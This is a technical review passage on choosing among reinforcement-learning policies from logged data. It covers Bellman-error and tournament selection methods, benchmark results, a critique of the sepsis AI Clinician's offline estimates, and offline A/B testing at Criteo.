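A service that ranks policies by offline estimates must first choose an estimator and, for most estimators, its settings. Fitted Q evaluation needs a model type, a learning rate and a number of rounds, and clipped importance weights need a clipping level. Different settings can rank the same candidates differently. The settings are hard to tune because checking the estimates requires live results for the candidates, and a service that had those results would have little need for the estimates. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Plain importance sampling has almost nothing to tune, but its variance is too high for long episodes.

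Published comparisons can hide how hard it is to choose an estimator's settings. *HOPE* (2023), which proposes an estimator for education and healthcare, ran a rival method, fitted Q evaluation, with four stopping thresholds and reported the one with the lowest true error or the highest rank correlation. This favored the rival method, but a hospital can't choose a threshold this way because it doesn't know the policies' true values.

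Some researchers rank policies without a separate estimator. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, uses the average value that the learning algorithm itself predicts at the end of training, although Paine and colleagues had found such predictions consistently too high. Always using the same learning algorithm doesn't solve the selection problem either. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that no algorithm dominated across 114 datasets and that the best ones differed substantially between environments. It also found a simple way to derive strong default settings, which may shorten the list of candidates.

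### Selection can be as hard as evaluation

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that selecting the best policy is, in the worst case, no easier than evaluating a policy, even though selection does not require knowing the policy's value.

If every estimate is accurate to within $\epsilon/2$, the earlier regret bound implies that choosing the highest estimate gives a loss of at most $\epsilon$. Selection therefore needs little more data than evaluation, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

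Conversely, suppose a service wants to know the value of a policy $\pi$ but has only a procedure that reliably selects a candidate within 1 hour of the best. The service adds a choice at the start of every episode between ending it at once, which gives $r$ hours, and continuing as usual. One candidate always ends the episode, so its value is exactly $r$. The other always continues and then follows $\pi$. The analyst sets $r$, so the log entries for the new step require no data collection. If the procedure selects the first candidate, $\pi$ is worth at most $r+1$ hours. Otherwise, it is worth at least $r-1$ hours.

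The analyst can now search for $J(\pi)$ by halving. If returns lie between 0 and 32 hours, the first question uses $r = 16$, and the second uses 8 or 24 depending on the answer. Five questions narrow the range to 1 hour, and its midpoint is within 1.5 hours of $J(\pi)$. A procedure that selects well from little data could therefore be used to evaluate well from little data, which is known to be impossible in some problems.

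The 2023 version of the paper describes such a problem. At each of $T$ steps, the action that the behaviour policy takes least often leads to the next step, and every other action leads to a state that never gives a reward. Only the last step can earn a reward. With $K$ actions, the behaviour policy completes the sequence in at most one episode in $K^T$, so the log rarely contains the last step's reward. Any reliable selection method then needs on the order of $K^{T-1}/\epsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. For two titles and thirty evenings, $K^{T-1}$ is about 537 million.

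Some selection problems are easy despite these results. If all the candidates are equally good, any choice is correct, even though evaluating them may be impossible. But the theorem means that, with a log of realistic size, there is no guarantee of selecting a good policy without assumptions about the environment, the log or the candidates.

### Selecting by Bellman error

Many learning algorithms produce a function $q(s,a)$ along with each policy. It predicts the return from taking action $a$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, and the policy takes the action with the highest prediction. The correct function satisfies the Bellman equation, written here without discounting:

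$$q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \max_{a'} q^*(s',a')\right].$$

The Bellman error of a candidate function $q$ is the average squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation when $q$ replaces $q^*$. Selecting the candidate with the smallest Bellman error avoids fitting a new value function for every policy.

The difficulty is that the log contains one outcome for each step, not the expectation. Suppose subscribers try the first episode of a series, after which half of them watch another 10 hours and half stop. Not counting the first episode, the correct function predicts 5 hours at the start, then 10 or 0 once the record shows which kind of subscriber this is. An incorrect function predicts 5, then 7.5 or 2.5. The squared temporal-difference (TD) error compares each prediction with the reward plus the prediction for the state that actually followed. Averaged over both steps,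 it is 12.5 for the correct function and 6.25 for the incorrect one. The correct function scores worse because its prediction of 5 is followed by 10 or 0, and the squared TD error includes that chance variation. The Bellman errors, which use the expectation, are 0 and 3.1 and rank the two functions correctly.

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues estimate the Bellman error with a method they call identifiable Bellman error selection (IBES):

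1. For each logged step, compute $\Delta = r + \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)$.
2. Fit several regression models $g(s,a)$ of different sizes to predict $\Delta$, and keep the one that predicts best on held-out steps.
3. Estimate the Bellman error as the average of $2g\Delta - g^2$, and select the candidate with the lowest estimate.

If $g$ equals the mean of $\Delta$ for every state and action, the average in step 3 equals the average of $g^2$, which is the Bellman error. In the example, $\Delta$ is $+5$ or $-5$ at the first step under the correct function, so $g$ is 0 there. The method partly avoids the circularity, because $\Delta$ doesn't change during fitting and we can use ordinary held-out data to choose the size of the model. Fitted Q evaluation has no equivalent test, since its targets depend on its own previous fit.

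The price is a stronger set of assumptions. The regret is at most

$$2T\sqrt{C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{sub}} + \varepsilon_{\text{est}})},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ is the error in estimating Bellman errors and $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}$ is the smallest Bellman error among the candidates. $C$ limits how much more often a candidate, or the optimal policy, may visit any state and action than the log does. More data reduces $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ but not $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}$. The limit is also loose. With thirty evenings, $C = 4$ and a combined error of 0.01 (a typical discrepancy of a tenth of an hour per evening), it is 12 hours, more than the baseline's whole value.

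| Method | What the log must cover | What the candidates must include |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Every action a candidate may take | No requirement |
| Fitted Q evaluation | The states and actions of all candidates | No requirement |
| IBES | The states and actions of all candidates and of an optimal policy | A value function with a small Bellman error |

Fitted Q evaluation also needs a regression model that can represent the values. The last requirement in the table is hard to check offline, and failing it can lead to a poor choice. A candidate whose function is $100q^*$ has an optimal policy, because multiplying by 100 doesn't change which action ranks first, but its Bellman error is huge. Selection by Bellman error would choose a slightly noisy copy of $q^*$ instead, however large the log. When the assumptions do hold, estimating Bellman errors can take much less data than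 estimating policy values, especially if the environment is deterministic, because the squared TD error then equals the Bellman error and no regression is necessary.

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues compared IBES with fitted Q evaluation on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm, each with and without random disturbances. IBES often had lower regret when the log was small. With about 1,000 episodes, fitted Q evaluation did very well when the log covered all the candidates, and IBES did better when the log also included near-optimal behaviour. Fitted Q evaluation tended to fail by greatly overestimating one candidate, and IBES by picking a function that had a small Bellman error but gave a mediocre policy. Using fitted Q evaluation to pick ten candidates and IBES to choose among them worked consistently well, and better than either method alone.

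Neither method was dependable on larger problems. The researchers used half of one million recorded steps from the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest to train policies and the other half to select among them. None of the methods, including the combination, consistently beat choosing a policy at random. In one Breakout test, IBES tended to pick barely trained policies, because their value functions were small everywhere and so had small Bellman errors. In a separate test with 90 policies per game, the rank correlation between fitted Q estimates and true performance was 0.12 on Seaquest and 0.02 on Breakout. These results come from a single network design, which the researchers fixed in advance because they saw no clear way to choose one. A different design might have done better, but the researchers could not have identified it from the logged data.

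### Tournaments between value functions

The circularity becomes a more manageable problem if the service runs fitted Q evaluation with many settings and then chooses among the results. For one policy $\pi$, it has $m$ functions $Q_1, \dots, Q_m$ and wants the one closest to the true $Q^\pi$. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy replaces the maximum over next actions with $\pi$'s own choice. Write $Q(s',\pi)$ for the average of $Q(s',a')$ over $\pi$'s actions, and

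$$e_i = Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_i(s',\pi)$$

for the discrepancy of $Q_i$ at a logged step. If $Q_i$ is correct, $e_i$ averages zero for every state and action.

The batch value-function tournament, which Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang introduced in 2021, compares candidate value functions in pairs. For each pair, it groups the logged steps to which both functions assign similar values, averages the targets $r + \gamma Q_i(s',\pi)$ within each group, and measures how far $Q_i$ is from those averages. Averaging removes the chance variation that distorts the squared TD error. If one of the two functions is correct, it is nearly constant within every group, so the grouping introduces little error. Each function's score is its largest distance against any opponent, and the function with the lowest score wins. The analyst still has to choose the width of the groups. If they are so narrow that each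 holds a single step, the score becomes the squared TD error. Halving the method's error also takes about 16 times as much data, compared with the usual 4 times.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues removed the grouping. Their LSTD-Tournament multiplies the discrepancy by each of the competing functions in turn and takes the largest average:

$$\max_{k}\left|\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} Q_k(s_t,a_t)\,e_{i,t}\right|.$$

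Nothing is squared, so chance variation cancels, and the ordinary factor of 4 applies. The guarantee assumes that the true function is among the candidates.

Testing such methods requires value functions of known quality. Earlier studies produced them with fitted Q evaluation, which is unstable and gives little control over quality. Liu, Zhao and colleagues built 15 versions of a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, with different gravity, and another 15 with different amounts of noise. They treated one version as real, drew 3,200 logged steps from it, and computed each version's value function by simulation. A selector then had to find the version that best predicted the value of each of 15 policies. LSTD-Tournament was reliable throughout. Other methods sometimes beat it but failed badly when a different version was treated as real. The batch value-function tournament mostly matched the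 squared TD error, probably because 3,200 steps were too few to form useful groups. Selection was hardest when the versions differed by an intermediate amount, because nearly identical versions give nearly the same answer and very different ones are easy to tell apart.

### Pairwise Bellman validation

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, address two weaknesses of LSTD-Tournament. In practice none of the candidates is exactly right, and the guarantee deteriorates when candidates are nearly alike, as they often are when an analyst varies one setting slightly.

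Their method, pairwise Bellman validation, multiplies the discrepancy by the difference between two functions, $h_{ij} = Q_i - Q_j$. If $Q_j$ happens to be correct, $h_{ij}$ is exactly the error of $Q_i$, and the average product of the two reflects the squared error of $Q_i$. The analyst doesn't know which function is correct, so the method tries them all:

1. Fit the candidate functions on one part of the log and keep the rest for validation.
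2. For each candidate $i$ and each opponent $j$, compute on the validation steps

$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac1n\sum_t h_{ij}(s_t,a_t)\,e_{i,t}\right| - \frac14\left|\frac1n\sum_t h_{ij}(s_t,a_t)\left[h_{ij}(s_t,a_t) - \gamma h_{ij}(s'_t,\pi)\right]\right|.$$

3. Include among the opponents a function that is zero everywhere, which improved results in the experiments.
4. Score each candidate by its largest $M_{ij}$ and select the candidate with the lowest score.

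The second term of $M_{ij}$ is a penalty. Without it, a very wrong opponent would make $h_{ij}$ large and inflate even the best candidate's score, because that candidate also has some discrepancy. The first term grows in proportion to $h_{ij}$ and the penalty grows with $h_{ij}^2$, so very wrong opponents lose their influence. In the example of the series, with unlimited data, the scores are as follows.

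| Score (lowest wins) | Correct function | Rival function |
|---|---|---|
| Squared TD error | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Bellman error | 0 | 3.1 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 0 | 6.25 |
| Pairwise Bellman validation | 0 | 2.3 |

The main assumption is coercivity. It requires that, for the difference $h$ between any candidate and the best one, the absolute value of the average of $h(s,a)\,[h(s,a) - \gamma h(s',\pi)]$ over the log is at least $\kappa$ times the average of $h(s,a)^2$, for some positive $\kappa$. This can fail when the policy leads from logged states to states where the candidates disagree more. It always holds, with $\kappa = 1-\gamma$, if the log comes from the policy under evaluation. For other logs, one simple sufficient condition limits how much more frequent any state and action may become after one step under the policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is about 2%, so few real logs would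 meet it, though coercivity may still hold when they don't.

Under this and some technical conditions, the chosen function's error is at most the best candidate's error, plus $2/\kappa$ times the square root of that candidate's Bellman error, plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the log's size. A weighted version, which weights each step by how often the policy would visit it relative to the log, doesn't need coercivity. The analyst has to estimate those ratios, and van der Laan and colleagues provide a second tournament for choosing among the estimates. The weighted version also adds settings to choose. They suggest discarding ratio estimates with an effective sample below 1% or 5% of the log, and softening the selected weights by an amount whose best value differed between environments.

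The table shows the average absolute error in policy value after each method chose a function using 3,200 validation steps. The first three columns use the Hopper tests of Liu, Zhao and colleagues. The last column uses policies from Fu and colleagues' benchmark, with 60 fitted Q functions for each of 220 combinations of environment, dataset and policy. Errors in that column are a share of the range between the lowest and highest policy values.

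| Method | Hopper, main tests | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, five models | Fu and colleagues' policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| Pairwise validation, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, rescaled | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

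Pairwise validation won clearly on Hopper, where simulation guarantees at least one good candidate function. When the candidates were fitted to data, as a service's would be, the tournaments were nearly tied and the typical error was about 60% of the gap between the best and worst policies. A tournament can only choose among the functions it is given, and poor coverage may make all sixty wrong. Weighting did help when van der Laan and colleagues built logs in which the policy being evaluated had produced about a tenth of the episodes.

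### How well estimators rank policies

Errors this large may not change a ranking if the candidates share them. *DT²* (2026), a paper on digital twins, argues that the biases of fitted Q evaluation tend to cancel in this way. The Atari results are evidence against relying on this, because the ranking was almost random even though all 90 policies in each game had the same network design. Choosing a different value function for each policy, as a tournament allows, could make the errors cancel less.

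Early benchmarks were more encouraging. Paine and colleagues reported in 2020 that fitted Q evaluation was useful for choosing among policies, but TD errors were not. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, fitted Q evaluation and learned models of the environment did better than other methods on most datasets in Fu and colleagues' 2021 benchmark, though no method was best in every setting.

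Later results depend heavily on the log. Rawat ranked a set of discount policies whose true values spanned 0.34 reward units. The rank correlation between fitted Q evaluation's estimates and the true values was −0.04 with a log from a single randomised policy and −0.33 with a log from the policy in use. The weighted estimators did little better with the randomised log, because its 500 episodes had an effective sample size of about 1.5.

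The most recent comparison, *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, published in August 2026, covers one-step decisions about whom to treat. When all candidates were evaluated on the same log, which was aligned with one of them, the direct method picked the best of three candidates 68% of the time and importance sampling 57%, against 33% for a random choice. On a more competitive list of six or seven candidates, they did so 34% and 32% of the time, against about 15% for a random choice. Importance sampling also favoured the candidate that was easiest to evaluate, choosing it up to 2.8 times as often as it was the best.

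The benchmark also shows that the choice of reference value can determine which estimator looks best. For three randomised trials, the true values are unknown, so the reference is itself an importance-weighted average. A weighted or doubly robust estimator was the most accurate on all three trials when the reference came from the same people as the estimates, but the direct method was the most accurate on all three when the reference came from different people. Estimates and references based on the same people share sampling error, which makes weighted estimators look more accurate than they are.

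Two further tests favour the doubly robust estimator as a default. Importance sampling was off by more than 10% in 6% of cases when it used the true behaviour probabilities. That share rose to between 37% and 63% with estimated probabilities, while the doubly robust estimator hardly changed. Weakening the outcome model on one of three families of simulated data raised the direct method's typical error from 3.6% to 9.9%, but the doubly robust estimator's only from 3.7% to 4.9%. All the logs were synthetic, and no behaviour probability was below 2%, so estimates could be less accurate on real logs with rarer actions.

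### Candidates trained for different rewards

An accurate estimator can still mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) studied a marketplace that chooses which push message to send each user. The outcome that matters, such as a purchase, comes weeks later, so teams train policies on a faster substitute, such as same-day activity. The candidate policies may then differ in the reward they were trained on as well as in their algorithm.

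Using responses as a substitute for purchases can favour the wrong messages. Active users may both respond more and buy more, so responses and purchases rise together across users even if the messages that get the most responses sell the least. In one such simulation, the correlation between substitute and outcome was +0.77 across users and −1.0 across messages. The policy that maximised the substitute would have come first in an offline ranking by that measure, but it sent the worst message and produced half as many purchases as random sending. Comparing the average substitute with the average outcome for each message can reveal this problem. In the real system, the correlation across messages was about −0.8, but with only five messages the interval around it was wide.

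Rewards that look equally good in a single offline estimate can also differ in how fast a policy learns from them. In another simulation, the same messages were best under two rewards, but the system observed one reward after every message and the other after only 10% of messages. Policies trained on the full log had equal estimated values. The researchers then replayed the log step by step, so that each policy learned as it would online. The policy with the frequent reward led by up to 50 percentage points before the two converged.

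A personalised policy should be compared with the best single message rather than with random sending. In a simulation where personalisation could not help, a personalised policy still beat random sending by 11.6% because it had learned which message was best on average. However, the log may not identify the best message. In 31% of runs, the message that looked best in the training data was not the best in the evaluation data.

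Lee and colleagues turn these lessons into an ordered list of checks, and stress that passing them justifies a live test, not deployment. There is little evidence from live use. In a later test, the policy trained on the reward they had chosen beat random assignment by 43% in one group of users, but there was no overall business gain. They attribute this to the messages being too similar in the largest group. They did not randomise users between the chosen reward and the original one.

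### Checks before trusting a ranking

**Effective sample size**, introduced with the Efron-Stein bound, falls as the weights become more concentrated. If the logging policy chose among five messages at random and a candidate always picks one specific message for each user, about a fifth of the records match the candidate, so 10,000 records count as about 2,000. A low effective sample size is a warning about any weighted estimate, including the doubly robust estimate. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) points out that the doubly robust estimate comes entirely from the model when no logged action matches the candidate.

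There is no universal cut-off for effective sample size. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* flagged cases with an effective sample below 36% of the log or with gaps in coverage. On one new set of simulations, importance sampling was off by more than 10% in 52% of flagged cases and 7% of the others. On another set, with far more records, no case was off by that much, whether flagged or not. Effective sample size was better at comparing logs than at comparing candidates within one log, where it ordered them correctly only 58% of the time.

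Estimated behaviour probabilities can make the check worse than chance. In the same benchmark, the measure ranked a bad estimate as riskier than a good one 85% of the time with the true probabilities and 84% with a flexible model of them. The rate fell to 54% with a logistic model and to 5% when the analyst assumed the same probability for everyone. Equal probabilities give all matching records the same weight, so the measure depends only on the number of matches. In those tests, matches were most common where the true probabilities were most extreme. An analyst should therefore test the model of the behaviour policy before using the check.

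If two reasonable estimators, or two random starts of the same estimator, rank different policies first, at least one is wrong, and the logged data may not show which. Their agreement is more informative the more independent they are. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports both doubly robust and fitted Q estimates, averages three random starts and repeats the analysis without clipping the weights, but both estimates use the same fitted functions. If those functions are wrong and few records have much weight, the two estimates will agree on the wrong answer. Agreement between a weighted estimate and a fitted one is better evidence, provided the effective sample is large enough to detect a difference between them.

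An estimate can be inaccurate even when its interval is narrow. Lee and colleagues evaluated a recommendation policy on about 10,000 logged displays from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN. The policy's click rate in its own log was 0.420%. The direct method gave a 95% interval of 0.438% to 0.474%, which excludes that rate. The intervals from importance sampling included it but were about 20 times as wide.

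A log can contain every action and still lack the states a candidate policy would reach. In Rawat's simulation, the randomised log included every discount, but the best policy spent 75% of its time in states below the first percentile of the logged states. Fitted Q evaluation underestimated that policy by 0.23 reward units, enough to distort the ranking. A log that combined data from several different past policies covered those states, reduced the error to 0.03 and raised the effective sample size.

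A service can keep the records of old policies and plan its next log around the candidate policies it expects to compare. Douglas and colleagues derive the best behaviour policy for this purpose in three cases: when the service knows the candidates and the rewards, when it knows neither, and when it has only rough estimates at the time of logging.

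## Offline selection in practice: sepsis treatment and online services

A hospital often has to choose a treatment policy from the offline estimate alone, while an online service can check the estimate with a live test.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used a lower confidence bound to choose a policy for treating sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors give these patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are uncertain and practice varies widely. The researchers trained the AI Clinician on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital.

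They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps and sorted the steps into 750 states by clustering 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. An action combined one of five dose levels of fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 actions. The only reward came at the end of the episode: +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The selection then worked as follows:

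1. Draw a random 80% of the admissions, cluster them into states, and count how often each action led from one state to another. Ignore transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
2. Compute the policy with the highest expected return according to these counts.
3. Estimate its value on the other 20% of admissions by self-normalised importance sampling, and bootstrap the estimate to get a 95% lower bound.
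4. Repeat this to get 500 candidates, and choose the one with the highest lower bound.

The researchers tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units in the United States. The median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. Half of the bootstrap results for the AI Clinician were between 84.3 and 87.7.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, convert such values into death rates. If the only reward comes after about $T$ steps and a share $m$ of patients die, the value is roughly $100\,\gamma^T(1-2m)$. In the external records, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. With 14 steps, the average length in the Boston data, the formula gives the doctors a value of about 58, close to the estimate. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to a death rate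 between 1% and 2%, or just under 8% without discounting. Either would be an extraordinary improvement from changing the doses of two existing treatments. Komorowski and colleagues themselves write that attempts to develop new treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce deaths from sepsis.

### Objections that a better bound could answer

The estimate depends on very few patients. To keep more patients in the calculation, the researchers evaluated a softened version of each policy, which takes the advised action 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining 24 actions. Still, a single step at which the doctor chose a different dose divides the patient's weight by about 2,400, other things being equal. If doctors took the advised action at 70% of steps, independently each time, they would follow the policy through all 14 steps for only 0.7% of patients.

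In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues evaluated a sepsis policy on 3,855 patients and found an effective sample size of only a few dozen. Three of them also helped develop the AI Clinician, but this was a different policy. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from medical records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, where doctors and policy mostly agree.

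Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended their policy against critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They report that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the advised action more than 5% of the time, and offer this as evidence that the system avoids treatments doctors almost never use. In the other 237 states, doctors had taken the advised action at most 5% of the time.

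A valid lower bound would account for the small sample and probably have fallen well below the doctors' value. The bootstrap can't be relied on to account for the small sample. If the few patients with large weights all survived, nearly every resample gives a value close to the maximum, which would fit the narrow range between 84.3 and 87.7. The reply cites earlier work, including that of Thomas and colleagues, for the view that bootstrapping is safe enough for healthcare, but Thomas and colleagues class it as only semi-safe.

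Choosing among 500 candidates adds to the problem because about 25 of the 95% lower bounds would be too high even if each were accurate on its own. With normal errors, a union bound over all 500 would raise the multiplier on the standard error from 1.645 to 3.72. Komorowski and colleagues report that the best policy's lower bound consistently exceeded the doctors' upper bound once they had built enough models, but the highest lower bound can never fall as models are added. The external test removes this selection bias from the final estimate.

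The choice of estimator also affects the comparison. Gottesman and colleagues divided 19,275 patients from the Boston database into training and test sets in 50 different ways. Without self-normalising, the estimates varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to 100. A self-normalised doubly robust estimator fairly consistently gave the learned policy a higher value than the doctors' treatment, but the advantage disappeared when they used self-normalised weights without a fitted model. The fitted model alone gave the learned policy a value of about 70. With their discount factor of 0.95, that would require every patient to survive and the average stay to fall by more than half.

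### Objections outside the bound

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the original article's 500 runs, a policy of giving no fluids and no vasopressors had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. They argue that importance sampling leaves out the hard cases. A patient who died despite intensive treatment counts against the doctors, but hardly affects the estimate for a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

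Komorowski and colleagues agree that the no-treatment estimate is misleading, because it uses only patients healthy enough to need no drugs. They deny that the AI Clinician benefits from the same bias, since it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them (30% of the time in the external records, against 17%). This shows that its policy differs from no treatment, but doesn't rule out a similar bias in its estimate. If the states captured how ill each patient was, the weights would correct for the good health of untreated patients by counting the few very ill ones more heavily. That correction evidently failed, either because the 750 states omit information the doctors used or because the log contains too few very ill patients who went untreated. The AI Clinician's estimate relies on the same states and the same kind of correction, so it could be wrong for the same reasons.

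A valid confidence bound could reflect the uncertainty from having too few patients, but bounds of the kind described so far don't account for hidden confounding from missing information. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a 2021 review, describes a sepsis simulation by Michael Oberst and David Sontag in which hidden confounders and limited data made off-policy estimates too optimistic. The simulator could compute what would have happened to each patient under the new policy, which hospital records can't show.

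The original article also compared death rates without using importance weights, and found the lowest rate among patients whose actual doses were closest to the advised doses. But sicker patients tend to receive larger doses and die more often, so this pattern could appear even if following the advice had no effect. If a policy advised no vasopressors, for example, the gap between actual and advised doses would equal the dose given, and deaths would again rise with the gap. The developers also acknowledge that they averaged the gaps over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than advised and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

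Advice of this kind is also sensitive to how the analyst defines the states. Gottesman and colleagues trained sepsis policies with 100 states and changed only the random starting point of the clustering that defined the states. The new policies agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. When policies recommend different treatments for the same patient, the recommendations usually can't all be best, and a doctor can't use a bound on one policy's value to decide which to follow.

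The doctors' policy is an estimate, and *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) reports that poorly calibrated probabilities can make off-policy estimates highly inaccurate. Komorowski and colleagues tested how much their result depended on this estimate by re-estimating the doctors' policy from 500 different clusterings while keeping the recommended policy fixed. The recommended policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of cases, so the reported advantage was no longer clear in about a third of them.

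One of the weaker criticisms came from Jeter and colleagues, who built their own version of the system and showed a patient for whom it advised no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. As the developers point out, this version used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so its advice is not evidence about the original. In response to another question, the developers simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and obtained a death rate of 22.47%, compared with the recorded 22.5%. This suggests that the model describes existing practice well, but it doesn't test the model's predictions for treatments that doctors seldom gave.

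The reward can also be wrong, in which case a lower bound on expected return is a bound on the wrong quantity. The AI Clinician's reward counts only survival, and Jeter and colleagues object that the system therefore never learns to keep blood pressure at a safe level. The developers answer that treatments which improve such short-term measures have sometimes worsened survival. Short-term rewards can also accumulate over a long stay and offset the penalty for a death. *ABC'S of AI* raises this problem with OVISS, a later sepsis study that deducted 20 points for a death and gave 1 point for each reduction in vasopressor dose. Twenty such reductions would cancel out a death.

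### Ranking simulated sepsis policies

In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies on simulated sepsis patients, varying the neural network's size, the learning rate and the training length. Each patient had four vital signs and might have diabetes, and the policy could give or withhold antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The return was 1 for survival and −1 for death. The researchers ranked the policies using 10,000 separate episodes in which treatment was random, and repeated the experiment ten times.

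| Estimator | Rank correlation with true values | Models to fit for 96 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 | 1,920 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.74 | 1 |
| Learned model of the environment | 0.66 | 2 |
| Self-normalised doubly robust | 0.64 | 1,921 |

Fitted Q evaluation ranked the policies best but required by far the most computation of the basic methods, with 20 successive regressions per policy. The importance sampling estimates were often far from the true values, but they separated policies with positive values from those with negative ones fairly well. The doubly robust estimator ranked the policies worse than either of these methods and sometimes chose a policy more than 0.5 below the best. Scores from the learning algorithm's value estimates or TD errors had rank correlations below 0.3.

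Tang and Wiens propose a two-stage method to reduce computation. Importance sampling first picks a promising subset of policies, and fitted Q evaluation then ranks only those. With 24 policies in the subset, this requires about a quarter as many regressions, and regret was equal to or slightly lower than with fitted Q evaluation alone. The method works because the first stage only has to keep a good policy in the subset, and all the estimators usually ranked one of the best policies in their top five. With only 500 validation episodes, importance sampling became too noisy and sometimes removed the good policies, but the two-stage method still worked well with 1,000 or more.

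The simulated task was easier than real sepsis care because random treatment covered every action well and the record contained the patient's full state, with no missing or noisy measurements. Tang and Wiens also tried logs from a nearly optimal policy that explored 10% of the time. Regret rose somewhat, but the two-stage method still matched fitted Q evaluation. They did not test selection by lower bounds, so the experiment supports their choice of estimator but doesn't show whether the AI Clinician's selection rule was good.

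### Four-hour records

Fitted Q evaluation can also rank policies well in a simulator and fail on hospital data if the data misrepresent the order of events. Jeter and colleagues raised this concern about the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure may collapse, prompt a dose of vasopressor and recover within one step, so the data for that step show a patient with normal pressure receiving a drug for low pressure. The developers accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

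Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, tested the effect of such steps on insulin treatment. In real intensive-care records, they looked for glucose measurements that led to a change in insulin dose within the same step. A common way of processing the data pairs each dose with measurements from the previous step, to avoid using information from after the decision. In more than 70% of those cases, this made the high glucose reading that prompted the dose seem to come after it.

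They then trained policies on 30 virtual diabetes patients in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal tests. Two of their three learning algorithms substantially outperformed the simulated doctor when trained on unprocessed data, but all three did worse than the simulated doctor when trained on data in four-hour steps. Fitted Q evaluation was reasonably accurate on the unprocessed data. When both training and evaluation used the four-hour data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

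The size of this effect in sepsis is unknown. The simulated patients had fewer measurements than real ones, and the simulator timed decisions at random, whereas a doctor intervenes sooner when a patient deteriorates. But the experiment shows that an offline estimate can fail to reflect the damage done by the same data processing used to produce the policy.

Tests on patients remain rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that learned policies from existing records. Only three evaluated their policies in a prospective human trial, two used simulators, and 45 relied entirely on past data. There seems to be no published trial of whether patients do better when doctors follow the AI Clinician's advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used its recommendations in an experiment with 24 patient scenarios,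 but studied how advice affects prescribing rather than patient outcomes. The developers said from the start that the system needed prospective trials, and their reply describes it as a proof of concept nowhere near ready for clinical use.

### Predictions and live results at Criteo

Online services can run live tests far more easily. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) studied 39 A/B tests at the advertising company Criteo, in which some users received product recommendations from the current system and others from a new one. For each test, the researchers used only the current system's log to predict how much the new system would change a click-based measure, then compared the prediction with the observed change.

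Each action was an ordered list of products, so there were a huge number of possible actions, and the importance weights could be huge too. The researchers therefore capped the weights. In one test, they needed a cap below about 100 to keep the variance low enough to detect a 1% improvement, but a cap above $10^{23}$ to guarantee that the bias was small enough. They used 100 and tried to correct the bias in other ways.

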